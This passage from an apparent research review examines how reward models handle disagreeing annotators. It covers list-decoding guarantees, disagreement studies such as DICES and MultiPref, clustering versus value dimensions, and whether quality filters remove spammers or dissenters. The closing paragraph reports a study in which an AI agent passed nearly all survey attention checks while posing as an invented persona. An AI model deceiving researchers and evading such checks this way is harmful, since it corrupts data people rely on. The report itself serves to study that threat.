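4. After each round, keep a candidate only if enough annotators' labels fit it better than they fit any distant rival. This stops the list from growing.

The table shows what the two theorems require for an error of about σ. All the figures except the 2022 list lengths leave out constants, so they are better for comparing how requirements grow than for choosing between the methods.

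| Group share | Labels per annotator, 2022 | List length, 2022 | Labels per annotator, 2025 | List length, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 64 | 130 | 4 |
| 10% | 90 | 400 | 350 | 10 |
| 1% | 2,800 | 40,000 | 1,400 | 100 |

As the share falls from 10% to 1%, the 2022 requirement grows about 31-fold and the 2025 requirement only fourfold, but the 2025 method needs stronger assumptions about the features and many more annotators. With 100 features, its detailed bound exceeds 10²⁰ annotators even at the simplest setting, although such bounds often overstate what an algorithm needs in practice. The 2022 method needs about d/w² genuine annotators, which is 1,600 for group A and 10,000 for group B. In the hypothetical project, A has 250 members and B has 100, which by this formula would allow about 15 features for A and one for B.

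An error of σ is also too large to be useful when the noise is nearly as big as a typical reward gap. In both methods, halving the error takes four times as many labels from each person.

### A calculation for picks

Both theorems assume numeric labels, but the first step of the 2025 method also makes sense for picks. It can count a pick of answer 1 as +1 and a pick of answer 2 as −1, multiply each value by its x, and average the products over one annotator's labels. If the features are bell-shaped and uncorrelated, with a standard deviation of 1, this average points in the direction of β.

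If a typical reward gap is 2, members pick their group's favoured answer about 78% of the time. The expected average has a length of 0.61, and each annotator's own average varies around it with a standard deviation of at most 1/√n in every direction. A basic list guarantee for means has an error of about 1/√(nw). With one label per person, that error is 3.2 for group B, about five times the length of the expected average. Reducing the error to half that length takes about 44 labels per person for group A and 109 for group B, again ignoring constants.

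This is the most favourable case for applying the list guarantees to preference data. It depends heavily on the features, because the average can point in the wrong direction when they are lopsided. The third step of the 2025 method is harder to apply to preference data. Subtracting a prediction from a label leaves another linear regression only if the label is a number rather than a pick, so the theorem's improvements would need a new proof.

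### How many labels do people supply?

In PRISM, the average participant's ratings of replies to opening messages yield at most about 32 pairs. These pairs overlap, so they carry less information than 32 separate choices. PluriHarms has enough ratings per person for either group in the calculation above, but it covers only 100 people.

Companies that employ contractors have too few annotators for these guarantees. InstructGPT's team of about 40 would include about four members of a 10% group, and the theorems need thousands. But if each contractor labels far more comparisons than there are features, one contractor's batch is enough to estimate that person's weights, as Diakonikolas and colleagues point out. The developer can then fit a reward to each contractor separately and compare the results.

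Many projects fall between these cases. In *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches*, Jain, Sen and colleagues (2023) cite evidence from recommendation systems that most users rate only a few items while a small number rate hundreds. Their method uses both kinds of people. Two labels from the same person have independent errors, which cancel out when the algorithm combines the pairs across thousands of people. This reveals the few directions that distinguish the groups, and the algorithm then compares the people with more labels along only those directions.

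For group B and 100 features, the formula requires about 10,000 people with two labels each and 32 people with three or four labels each, ignoring constants and logarithms. The guarantee holds only against a weaker kind of adversary. Untrusted people may label however they like, but the comparisons they label must have well-behaved features, and their batches can't depend on what honest people did.

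The first condition suits preference labelling better than it suits most other applications, because the developer usually chooses the comparisons. It could fail in a project like PRISM, where people write their own prompts and a hostile user could write strange ones. The second condition fails if saboteurs coordinate after seeing other people's labels. Like the other regression theorems, this one assumes numeric labels.

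### From linear rewards to language models

A language-model reward model usually ends in a linear step, which multiplies the network's internal features by a set of weights. A developer could freeze the network and treat only those weights as unknown. But Llama 2 7B, for example, has 4,096 such features, so the 2022 formula would require about 66,000 genuine members of group A or 410,000 of group B. The features would also have to vary by roughly similar amounts in every direction, which training doesn't ensure.

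Using fewer features would reduce the number of annotators required. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modeling, which trains a small set of reward heads on the whole population and represents each annotator by their weights on those heads. With ten heads, the formula requires 160 genuine annotators for group A, fewer than the project's 250, and 1,000 for group B. But the heads are learned from the crowd's labels. If 65% of annotators are untrusted and no head captures what group B cares about, no set of weights can represent B's values.

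Groups that disagree on only a few prompts are even harder to separate. Suppose two groups favour different answers in 10% of comparisons. If the features are normally distributed, the groups' weight vectors are only 18 degrees apart and differ by about 0.31 of their length. An estimate that is off by half that length can't separate them. By the calculation used for picks, getting the error below half the distance between the groups would take about 450 labels per person for group A and 1,100 for group B. If the groups differ about bluntness only when the prompt concerns religion, a linear reward needs a feature that combines bluntness and religion. Otherwise, it gives bluntness the same weight on every subject.

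The developer also has to guess the smallest group's share. Lowering the guess from 10% to 5% raises the number of labels the 2022 method needs per person from 90 to about 270, and its maximum list from 400 candidates to 1,600. Choosing from a long list doesn't take many trusted labels. By the rule used earlier for trusted samples, 41 would usually be enough for 400 candidates. Das and colleagues note that a developer can also hold back some of an annotator's own labels and use them to find the candidate that suits that person. The two-stage method stops small groups from loosening the guarantee for large ones, but it estimates means, and nobody seems to have extended it to regression on picks.

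List-decodable methods also appear to have no published tests on preference comparisons or language-model reward models. Jain and colleagues' experiments, for example, use simulated regression data. The theorems show that keeping each annotator's labels together makes a short list possible in some idealised settings, but not that a developer who ran one of these algorithms on real preference labels would find even one value group.

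## What studies find when annotators disagree with one another

Methods for recovering value groups assume that such groups exist. Most preference datasets can't be used to test this, because they have only one label per pair of answers or don't record who gave it. Even PRISM can't be used, because each participant rated answers in their own conversations, so no two people judged the same item. The best evidence comes from a few datasets in which several people labelled the same items.

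### Length, format and vague prompts

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two preference datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators compared each pair and noted whether they had a slight preference, a significant one or none. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was significant. That was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

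The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and noted what might have divided the annotators. A pair could have several causes.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt with several sensible readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
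| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The table doesn't establish this, because the researchers saw the answers but not the annotators' reasons. It also has no row for annotator carelessness, since "Errors" refers to mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may miss or forgive. In one MultiPref example, two answers about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift are 356 and 53 words long. If an annotator had clicked at random, the result would still look like a disagreement about length.

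The amount of disagreement doesn't show whether annotators hold different values either. If four annotators had the same reward function and each picked the favoured answer 88% of the time, with no ties, they would still fail to agree unanimously on about 40% of pairs. The table is better read as a list of things sincere people could have disagreed about. Few of them require separate reward models. For example, a chatbot can ask what the user meant by a vague prompt or how long an answer should be.

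Some contested pairs may involve no conflict, because people who like both answers still have to choose one. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants instead marked each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two answers. But participants accepted 65% of the answers overall, and random acceptances at that rate would have produced about 80%. The result shows that people often accept more than one answer, but it doesn't establish that each acceptance reflects a considered view.

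### What reward models make of contested pairs

Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two answers that divide people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this with several models based on Llama 3 8B. One learned to predict HelpSteer2's ratings, with each pair's labels combined by majority. On average, it scored the answers 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 for contested pairs and 1.34 for those with significant preferences on both sides, which is closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for agreed ties.

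A small reward gap between two answers also did not help detect conflict. In comparisons between a sharply contested pair and another pair, a Bradley-Terry model gave the contested pair the smaller gap 46% of the time in MultiPref and 48% in HelpSteer2, slightly worse than chance. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's didn't help. A model that predicted both an average reward and a spread for each answer raised these figures to 62% and 58%, and predicted which answer people preferred just as well.

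These are small models from 2024, so larger ones may do better, but at any model size, choices reveal reward gaps only relative to the spread. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds "anchor" labels to set the scale. However, its data preparation drops every pair with evenly split votes, so the model never trains on two-against-two splits, where a conflict of values would be most visible. A wide spread also shows only that labels vary, not whether values or careless clicks are responsible.

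### Experts against crowdworkers

Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each MultiPref pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used this to compare the groups. The two experts gave different labels to the same pair 50.1% of the time, so experts do not share a single set of preferences.

On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups nevertheless chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. This looks like a difference in values, but ordinary mistakes could explain it. Suppose all four people share the same preferences and pick the favoured answer 80% of the time. Ignoring ties, the share of such pairs with opposite winners would be

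2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² ≈ 11%

The groups' majority labels differed about as often when the answers came from closely matched models (48%) as when one model was much better (51%). Under Bradley-Terry, mistakes should become rarer as the gap in quality grows. Either the disagreement comes at least partly from something other than honest mistakes, such as carelessness or different tastes, or a model's overall quality is a poor guide to the quality of a particular answer.

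### A hundred people rate the same conversations

With only four labels per pair, it is hard to tell a 50/50 split from a 75/25 one. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many more in *DICES Dataset*. They used conversations of up to five turns in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. One part of the dataset, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations, each rated by the same 123 people in the United States. The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater was counted as judging the reply unsafe.

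The researchers removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 raters, 57 women and 47 men. Of the 104, 49 were Gen Z, 28 were millennials and 27 were older. Twenty-five were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. They rated conversations safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time.

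*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports low agreement among DICES annotators, with a score of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, though this seems to include the annotators whom Aroyo and colleagues removed. The paper also reports that demographic traits predicted these ratings only weakly.

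Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within ethnic groups and found that the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most on a measure that corrects for chance, but white raters agreed most, and multiracial raters least, when the measure was the share of raters who chose the most popular rating. The researchers conclude that some demographic traits affect perceptions of safety more than others.

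A safety expert also labelled each conversation in DICES-350 and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. Random errors by the expert alone would probably not be so one-sided. The crowd may have had a higher threshold for calling something unsafe, which would be a difference in values, or it may have missed harms that experts are trained to notice, which would be error.

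Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. More raters wouldn't solve this. 104 ratings are enough to estimate the split on a conversation to within about ten percentage points, but each person rated it only once, so the ratings don't show whether anyone would give the same answer again.

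### Small differences between groups

DICES also has a larger part, DICES-990, with raters in both the United States and India. It is one of eight safety datasets that Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed together. The datasets contain about 350,000 ratings by 9,600 people. For numerical ratings, the basic model is

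rating = overall average + rater's severity + item's severity + remainder

The researchers first estimated how much severity varies from rater to rater. They then measured how much of that variation was accounted for by raters' age, gender and, where known, ethnicity. They did the same with cultural zones, which are sets of countries that give similar answers in the World Values Survey. The table gives both results as percentages of the variation between raters, for four of the datasets and as an average for all eight.

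| Dataset | Demographic traits | Cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| PRISM | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| D3 (offensive comments) | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| CulturalFrames (stereotypes in images) | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| Average of all eight | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Both kinds of label improved the predictions significantly in six of the eight datasets, but the effects are small. If two equally large groups account for 5% of the variation in severity, the other 95% is between people in the same group. Someone who knew exactly how severe a rater was could then guess the rater's group correctly 59% of the time.

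However, this calculation measures only how severely people rate overall. If one group objects to insults to religion and another objects equally often to insults about sexuality, their average severity is the same, so the model shows no difference between them. Their disagreement is counted in the remainder, along with slips and random clicks. The 95% therefore doesn't estimate how much values vary within groups.

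Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that divide cultures. They sorted countries into four quadrants by whether people's values are more traditional or secular and whether they emphasise survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items would probably be judged unsafe by raters from exactly one quadrant and safe by raters from the others. DICES-990 had 130 such conversations. The quadrant with the Indian raters alone objected to 107 of them, and the quadrant with the American raters alone objected to the other 23.

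One D3 comment criticised the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. If culture made no difference, all five objections would come from the second group about once in 1,287 times. That would be strong evidence if the comment had been chosen in advance, but among more than 4,000 comments, a few such splits could arise by chance. When the researchers required more certainty, the share of comments classed as culturally sensitive fell from about 10% to 3%.

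### When demographic labels help

A few unusual individuals can also create apparent demographic effects. The 2025 study that measured agreement in DICES found strong effects of race on politeness ratings in POPQUORN, a dataset about offensiveness and politeness. But if one severe rater labels 50 comments, a simple analysis counts those labels as 50 separate pieces of evidence about the rater's demographic group, although they describe only one person.

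*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) reports that grouping people by a single demographic trait significantly improved predictions of their answers only in a dataset of opinion-survey questions. The most informative traits in that dataset were political and religious affiliation, which is unsurprising because they are close to being values themselves.

The strongest case for demographic labels comes from comparisons of whole chatbots. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports that a chatbot's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. But ranks can exaggerate differences in preference. In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd labels typically changed a model's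 win rate by only about two percentage points. Jha calculates that changes of this size would alter the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time.

A developer should still recruit people of different ages and from different countries, because otherwise some views may be missing altogether. But in the 1,000-person project, a separate reward model for each age group would mostly average the preferences of people who disagree.

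### Three groups or one scale?

Sorting people by their choices avoids this problem, but it can divide a smooth range of tastes into groups that don't exist. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) used k-means to sort 348 people who had labelled English texts as sexist or not. People in the three clusters said "yes" to 22%, 44% and 64% of texts. For Spanish, two clusters scored best on the standard measure of cluster quality, but the researchers chose three because "yes" rates within one of the two ranged from 7% to 89%.

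These clusters could easily be low, middle and high bands on a single scale. The English clusters had a silhouette score of 0.43. If you spread people evenly along a line and cut it into three equal parts, the score is about 0.59, even though there are no gaps between the parts. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the study also used features such as how often a person agreed with the majority. But a moderately high score doesn't prove that separate groups exist.

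Better predictions don't show that annotators form distinct groups either. Suppose annotators' liking for short answers follows a bell curve. Splitting them at the middle into two groups accounts for 64% of the variation, and splitting them into three accounts for up to 81%. A mixture model would therefore predict choices much better than a single reward model, even though no distinct groups exist. There may also be no clear break between careful and careless annotators.

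*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct study of how people's values are distributed. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. One answer was a chatbot's default, and the researchers chose the other three to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. On the traditional–secular dimension, a traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1. The researchers averaged each person's scores, and did the same for survival and self-expression.

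The scores formed a single peak near "balanced", with many people on every side of it. If each country contained a few distinct camps, the scores should bunch in several places, so this pattern looks more like a continuum than a set of clusters.

The evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because each person's score on a dimension rests on only about seven answers. Suppose half the population picked the traditional answer 45% of the time, the balanced one 30% and the secular one 25%, and the other half had the traditional and secular rates swapped. The two groups would average 0.40 and 0.60, but individual scores would vary by about 0.15 within each group, so the combined scores would form a single peak. People who picked at random would also form a single peak, at 0.5, with some of them in every corner of the chart. To check how much of the spread is real, you could score each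 person separately on two halves of their answers and compare the results.

### Groups that the answers conceal

Real clusters can also stay hidden if annotators never get a choice that would separate them. Some people who tell a chatbot about a bereavement want a religious answer and others want a secular one, but they can't show this by choosing between two secular answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models and found that in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four answers didn't include any that expressed traditional values, or any that expressed survival values.

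Across the models tested, asking one model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. The researchers then trained chatbots to favour particular values, using an AI judge to label the pairs. Chatbots trained on the more varied sets beat the original models around 70% to 90% of the time, compared with about half the time for those trained on ordinary sets.

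The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. The dataset is much better for finding value groups than PRISM or MultiPref, but the researchers chose prompts and answers to bring out differences, which makes disagreement look more common than it would be in everyday use.

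### Replacing groups with dimensions

Low-rank reward models don't require annotators to form clusters, because each person has their own weights on the shared reward functions:

person's reward = w₁ × reward 1 + w₂ × reward 2 + …

In this model, one person can put a weight of 0.7 on the function for brevity and 0.3 on the one for detail, while another puts 0.6 and 0.4. A mixture model is the special case in which each person puts all their weight on a single function. If real groups exist, people's weights should bunch together with gaps between the bunches, so a developer can fit this model first and look for clusters afterwards.

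The LoRe method requires each person's weights to be positive and add up to one. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* drops this restriction, so that one person can dislike what another likes, and cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new user's weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the part of the reward that people share from the part that varies between them. Its method predicted choices more accurately than LoRe in tests on PRISM and Community Alignment. This suggests that modelling individual variation is useful, but beating another low-rank model doesn't show that dimensions describe people better than clusters do. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), some of the users were language models playing people with seven preset attributes, so their choices can't show how real people's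 tastes are distributed.

Continuous weights also make carelessness harder to detect. If reward 1 favours short answers and reward 2 favours long ones equally strongly, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 cancel out, and the model predicts that an annotator is equally likely to choose either answer. That prediction fits both someone who doesn't care about length and someone who isn't reading. A mixture model can include a separate component for random clicks, but with continuous weights, careless annotators end up in the middle of the range with those who have no strong preference.

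A continuum of tastes would also undermine some of the guarantees for lists. The two-stage algorithm from Dmitriev and colleagues needs real groups to be well separated. Standard list-decoding doesn't need this, but on a continuum, many overlapping sets of 100 annotators could count as a group with a 10% share, and the data would give no basis for choosing among them.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a collection of weighted reward functions that reflects how annotators split, without identifying groups. If 70% of annotators prefer answer 1, functions with 70% of the total weight should score it higher. They don't rely on groups because, they argue, preferences depend on context and people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. They prove that a fairly small collection can come close to matching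 the annotators' splits, however many annotators there are. The method doesn't require knowing who gave each label.

But a collection that matches the crowd also reproduces its noise. In the 1,000-person project, 115 of the 350 members of groups A and B, or 33%, pick answer 2 on the prompt that divides them. When the other 650 people click at random, answer 2 gets 44% of all picks, so the method has to give it 44% of the weight. Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove extreme reward functions without losing much accuracy. That wouldn't correct the error, because they count a function as extreme when its choices often differ from the crowd's, and the crowd includes the people who clicked at random.

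## Do quality filters remove careless annotators or dissenters?

Developers usually try to remove careless annotators before training a reward model. Some filters compare each person's labels with other people's, which requires no extra data. But these filters can also remove dissenters, because their labels differ from other people's too. Other filters check for signs of carelessness unrelated to opinions, such as failing to follow an instruction.

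Developers also filter pairs of answers. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which introduces a dataset for training and testing reward models, dropped 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on the better answer. In the 1,000-person project, a rule like this would discard the prompts that distinguish group A from group B, along with those where somebody misclicked.

### Two datasets that kept the spammers

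Researchers rarely publish the labels of people they reject, so it is hard to check whom a filter removes. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets but could use only two. One was DICES-350, a chatbot-safety dataset whose creators had flagged 19 of 123 raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers answered 16 questions on a seven-point scale, and the researchers who ran the survey had flagged 40 of them.

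Fleisig and colleagues scored every annotator in four ways, then removed the lowest scorers a few at a time:

- MACE estimates how often an annotator gives the right answer instead of spamming.
- CrowdTruth multiplies an annotator's agreement with other individuals by their agreement with the combined answers. Agreeing with high-scoring people counts for more, and disagreeing on items that divide everyone costs less.
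- Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Each annotator's score is their average kappa with everyone else.
- A random score provides a baseline.

DICES has 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers, so removing nobody classifies 104 (85%) correctly. Each removal raises that figure if the person is a spammer and lowers it otherwise, so a filter beats removing nobody only if more than half the people it removes are spammers. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method beat removing nobody at any cut-off. On DICES, MACE and kappa did so while removing fewer than 10% of annotators, but CrowdTruth quickly did worse. The best results came from removing the lowest-scoring 2% to 4%, which is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers stayed in the data.

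This measure treats losing a genuine annotator as just as bad as keeping a spammer, but a developer might accept losing a few genuine annotators to remove more spam. Fleisig and colleagues therefore also compared the average label on each item with the average among annotators nobody had flagged. The difference between these averages grew under every method once the filter had removed more than about 5% of annotators. Some growth is unavoidable because an average over fewer people is noisier, but on DICES, CrowdTruth increased the difference much faster than the other methods. It also reduced the variety of labels the most.

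Most of the flagged spammers had scores and answer patterns well within the normal range for genuine annotators. The few who stood out, mainly in DICES, gave unusually fixed answers. Filtering out annotators because their labels are unpredictable is therefore the wrong way to remove spammers.

### Why "safe" every time can look reliable

Suppose annotators judge 100 conversations. A typical annotator calls 30 of them unsafe, and any two typical annotators have 20 of these in common. They disagree about the other ten that each flagged, 20 in total, so they agree on 80% of conversations.

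Suppose a typical annotator calls 70 of 100 conversations safe and 30 unsafe. Someone who answers "safe" every time, without reading, agrees with that annotator on 70% of them. A sincere annotator who also calls 30 conversations unsafe, but worries about different harms, might have only ten of those 30 in common with the typical annotator. Each would then call 20 conversations unsafe that the other calls safe, so they would agree on only 60%.

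| Annotator | Unsafe verdicts shared with a typical annotator | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 20 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Always answers "safe" | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Sincere, different concerns | 10 | 60% | 0.05 |
| Flips a coin | 15 | 50% | 0 |
| Sincere, nearly opposite concerns | 3 | 46% | −0.29 |

A filter based on simple agreement removes annotators from the bottom of this table upwards, so it removes both dissenters before it reaches the person who always says "safe". CrowdTruth has the same weakness, and its weighting can make it worse. If the dissenters all have low scores, agreeing with one another does little to raise those scores.

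Kappa corrects for chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Someone who always says "safe" would agree with a typical annotator 70% of the time, but this is the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is zero. They rank slightly below the dissenter with different concerns, but a kappa filter would still remove the dissenter with nearly opposite concerns first.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested the filters on artificial spammers. All three methods did well when the spammers answered at random, but CrowdTruth and kappa failed when the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer. The researchers attribute this to the high agreement that fixed answers produce. That explanation is puzzling for kappa, because its correction for chance agreement should cancel the advantage. Kappa's formula gives 0/0 for two people who always give the same single answer,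 so the failure may come from how the software handles such pairs.

MACE caught every fixed spammer in DICES because it allows for annotators who habitually repeat one answer. It failed in the Mechanical Turk survey because the same answer was the most common one on most questions. A spammer who always chose that answer matched MACE's estimate of the truth perfectly, while genuine respondents sometimes differed from it.

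If the developer shuffles the positions of two answers, an annotator who always clicks on the left agrees with others only about half the time, but one who always picks the longer answer could still agree with them often.

### If most annotators are careless

The advice to remove fewer than 5% comes from datasets in which 15% and 19% of people were flagged. In the 1,000-person project, following it would remove fewer than 50 of the 650 untrusted annotators. Would an agreement filter work with a higher cut-off?

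Suppose 650 of the annotators click at random, groups A and B disagree on one prompt in five, and members pick their group's preferred response 90% of the time. On average, members of A agree with other annotators 60% of the time, members of B 58% and random clickers 50%. With enough labels per person, the filter could remove nearly all the clickers and keep both groups. But if A and B disagreed on more than about 70% of prompts, B's agreement would fall below 50%, and the filter would remove B before the clickers.

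Carelessness does much more damage when it has a common source. If all 650 careless annotators follow one rule unrelated to what either group wants, they agree with other annotators 82% of the time. Annotators in A and B still agree with others 60% and 58% of the time, so the filter removes every sincere annotator before any careless one.

Fleisig and colleagues' study doesn't test such cases, and neither of its datasets contains choices between two chatbot answers. Its spam flags come from earlier quality checks, which the researchers acknowledge can be wrong. In DICES, those checks looked for people who gave every conversation the same label, which may partly explain why the spammers who stood out had such fixed answers. Random clickers who passed the checks would count as genuine annotators.

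Filters can also suppress dissent without removing anyone. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and concluded that workers in precarious jobs often put compliance with the client ahead of their honest opinion, to avoid losing pay. An annotator who expects to be judged by agreement has a reason to guess what others will choose. If they do so, no later analysis of the labels can recover their own preference.

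### Checks that don't depend on opinions

A good attention check has an answer that people would give whatever their values. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues included tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt, so a dissenter had no reason to choose any other. If the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, the other answers might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a cruise.

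These tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and the researchers removed anyone who failed two or more. Annotators had to complete ten training tasks, or about one test each, so many careless people may never have had the chance to fail twice. The researchers also required written reasons for 28% of choices in the main phase, and removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted them in or appeared to use AI. In total, they removed more than 350 annotators. Judging reasons is fairer to dissenters than judging choices, but everyone had to write in English, including annotators in France, Italy and Brazil, so a reviewer could mistake weak English for weak reasoning.

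Standard attention and speed checks miss many bogus respondents. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020) examined 62,639 survey interviews and counted respondents as bogus if they gave several irrelevant written answers, took the survey more than once, said they lived abroad or approved of everything they were asked about. Of the bogus respondents, 84% passed an attention check that told them to choose "Silver", 87% did not finish suspiciously fast, and 76% passed both checks. On the crowdsourcing platform, bogus respondents took a median of 701 seconds, compared with 489 for everyone else.

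These checks do not seem to single out unusual opinions, though. Pew Research Center found that people flagged by traditional quality checks tended to express more common political views.

The same study shows why it is risky to identify bogus respondents by their opinions. Among respondents who gave several irrelevant answers and approved of President Donald Trump, 86% also approved of the 2010 health care law that he opposed. In the study's two more reliable samples, drawn from randomly chosen home addresses, only 12% of his supporters did. This combination of views is much more common among bogus respondents, but filtering on it can still remove more genuine respondents than bogus ones. If 50 of 1,000 Trump supporters in a survey were bogus, the filter would remove about 43 bogus respondents and 114 genuine ones.

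Repeating a question instead compares annotators with themselves, so a dissenter with stable views passes as easily as anyone else. However, the repeat has to be exact. One filter, which changes 18.6% of harm verdicts by Ghafouri and colleagues' headline count, relies on prompts that only share a theme.

A short consistency check is also easy to pass. Morning Consult, a polling company, reports that only 1% of respondents fail when it asks the same question twice, while 5% fail a multiple-choice arithmetic problem. Failing one check doesn't prove that someone is careless throughout the survey. YouGov, another polling company, found that moving a check later in a survey or changing its layout affects how many people pass, and that respondents' attention varies during a survey.

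### Three ways to screen a survey

A check can ignore people's opinions and still remove the wrong people. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three screening methods on a Pew survey of 11,114 American adults, conducted just after the 2024 presidential election:

1. Trap questions asked about things that almost nobody could truthfully claim. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that doesn't exist. Anyone who said "yes" to at least one of four such questions failed.
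2. A commercial prescreening service asked a few questions before the survey and checked each respondent's device, location and browser. Most of those who failed had given a problematic written answer.
3. Voter-file matching looked for each respondent in a national database of registered voters. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and the database contained a match for 73% of those.

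Nobody knows which respondents were bogus, so Mercer looked for signs of bad data among those who remained. One sign was answering "yes" to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions. Another was the order effect, which is how much more often people chose an option when it came first in the list.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
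| "Yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Problematic written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average order effect, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Trap questions did about as well as prescreening while removing far fewer people. Voter-file matching made the data worse, because the people who refused to give their details were mostly genuine. Only 3% of them answered "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, possibly somebody else. A developer who demands proof of identity from annotators could likewise lose genuine annotators who value their privacy.

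Removing bad data can make an estimate less accurate if two errors had been cancelling out, which is a reason not to judge a filter only by whether the reward model's average predictions improve. This could explain the last row of the table, where all three methods appear to do badly given that Trump won the election by about two points. Mercer attributes the result to the survey containing too many genuine Harris supporters, which bogus respondents had been hiding by claiming to have voted for the winner. In an earlier study, such respondents had mostly claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in the 2020 election.

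Trap questions were also 22 percentage points more likely to flag respondents who said they were Hispanic than white respondents. Mercer thinks many bogus respondents falsely claim to be Hispanic, perhaps because researchers are keen to recruit Hispanic people, or because these respondents say "yes" to everything. In preference data, such false claims would do the most damage to a small group's reward model. A developer who relaxed the filter because it seemed to discriminate against the group might let in more impostors.

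### When AI passes the checks

Attention checks are designed to catch people who don't read the question, so they can miss an AI agent that reads it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. The agent also kept its answers consistent with an invented persona, so checks for contradictions would not reliably catch it.

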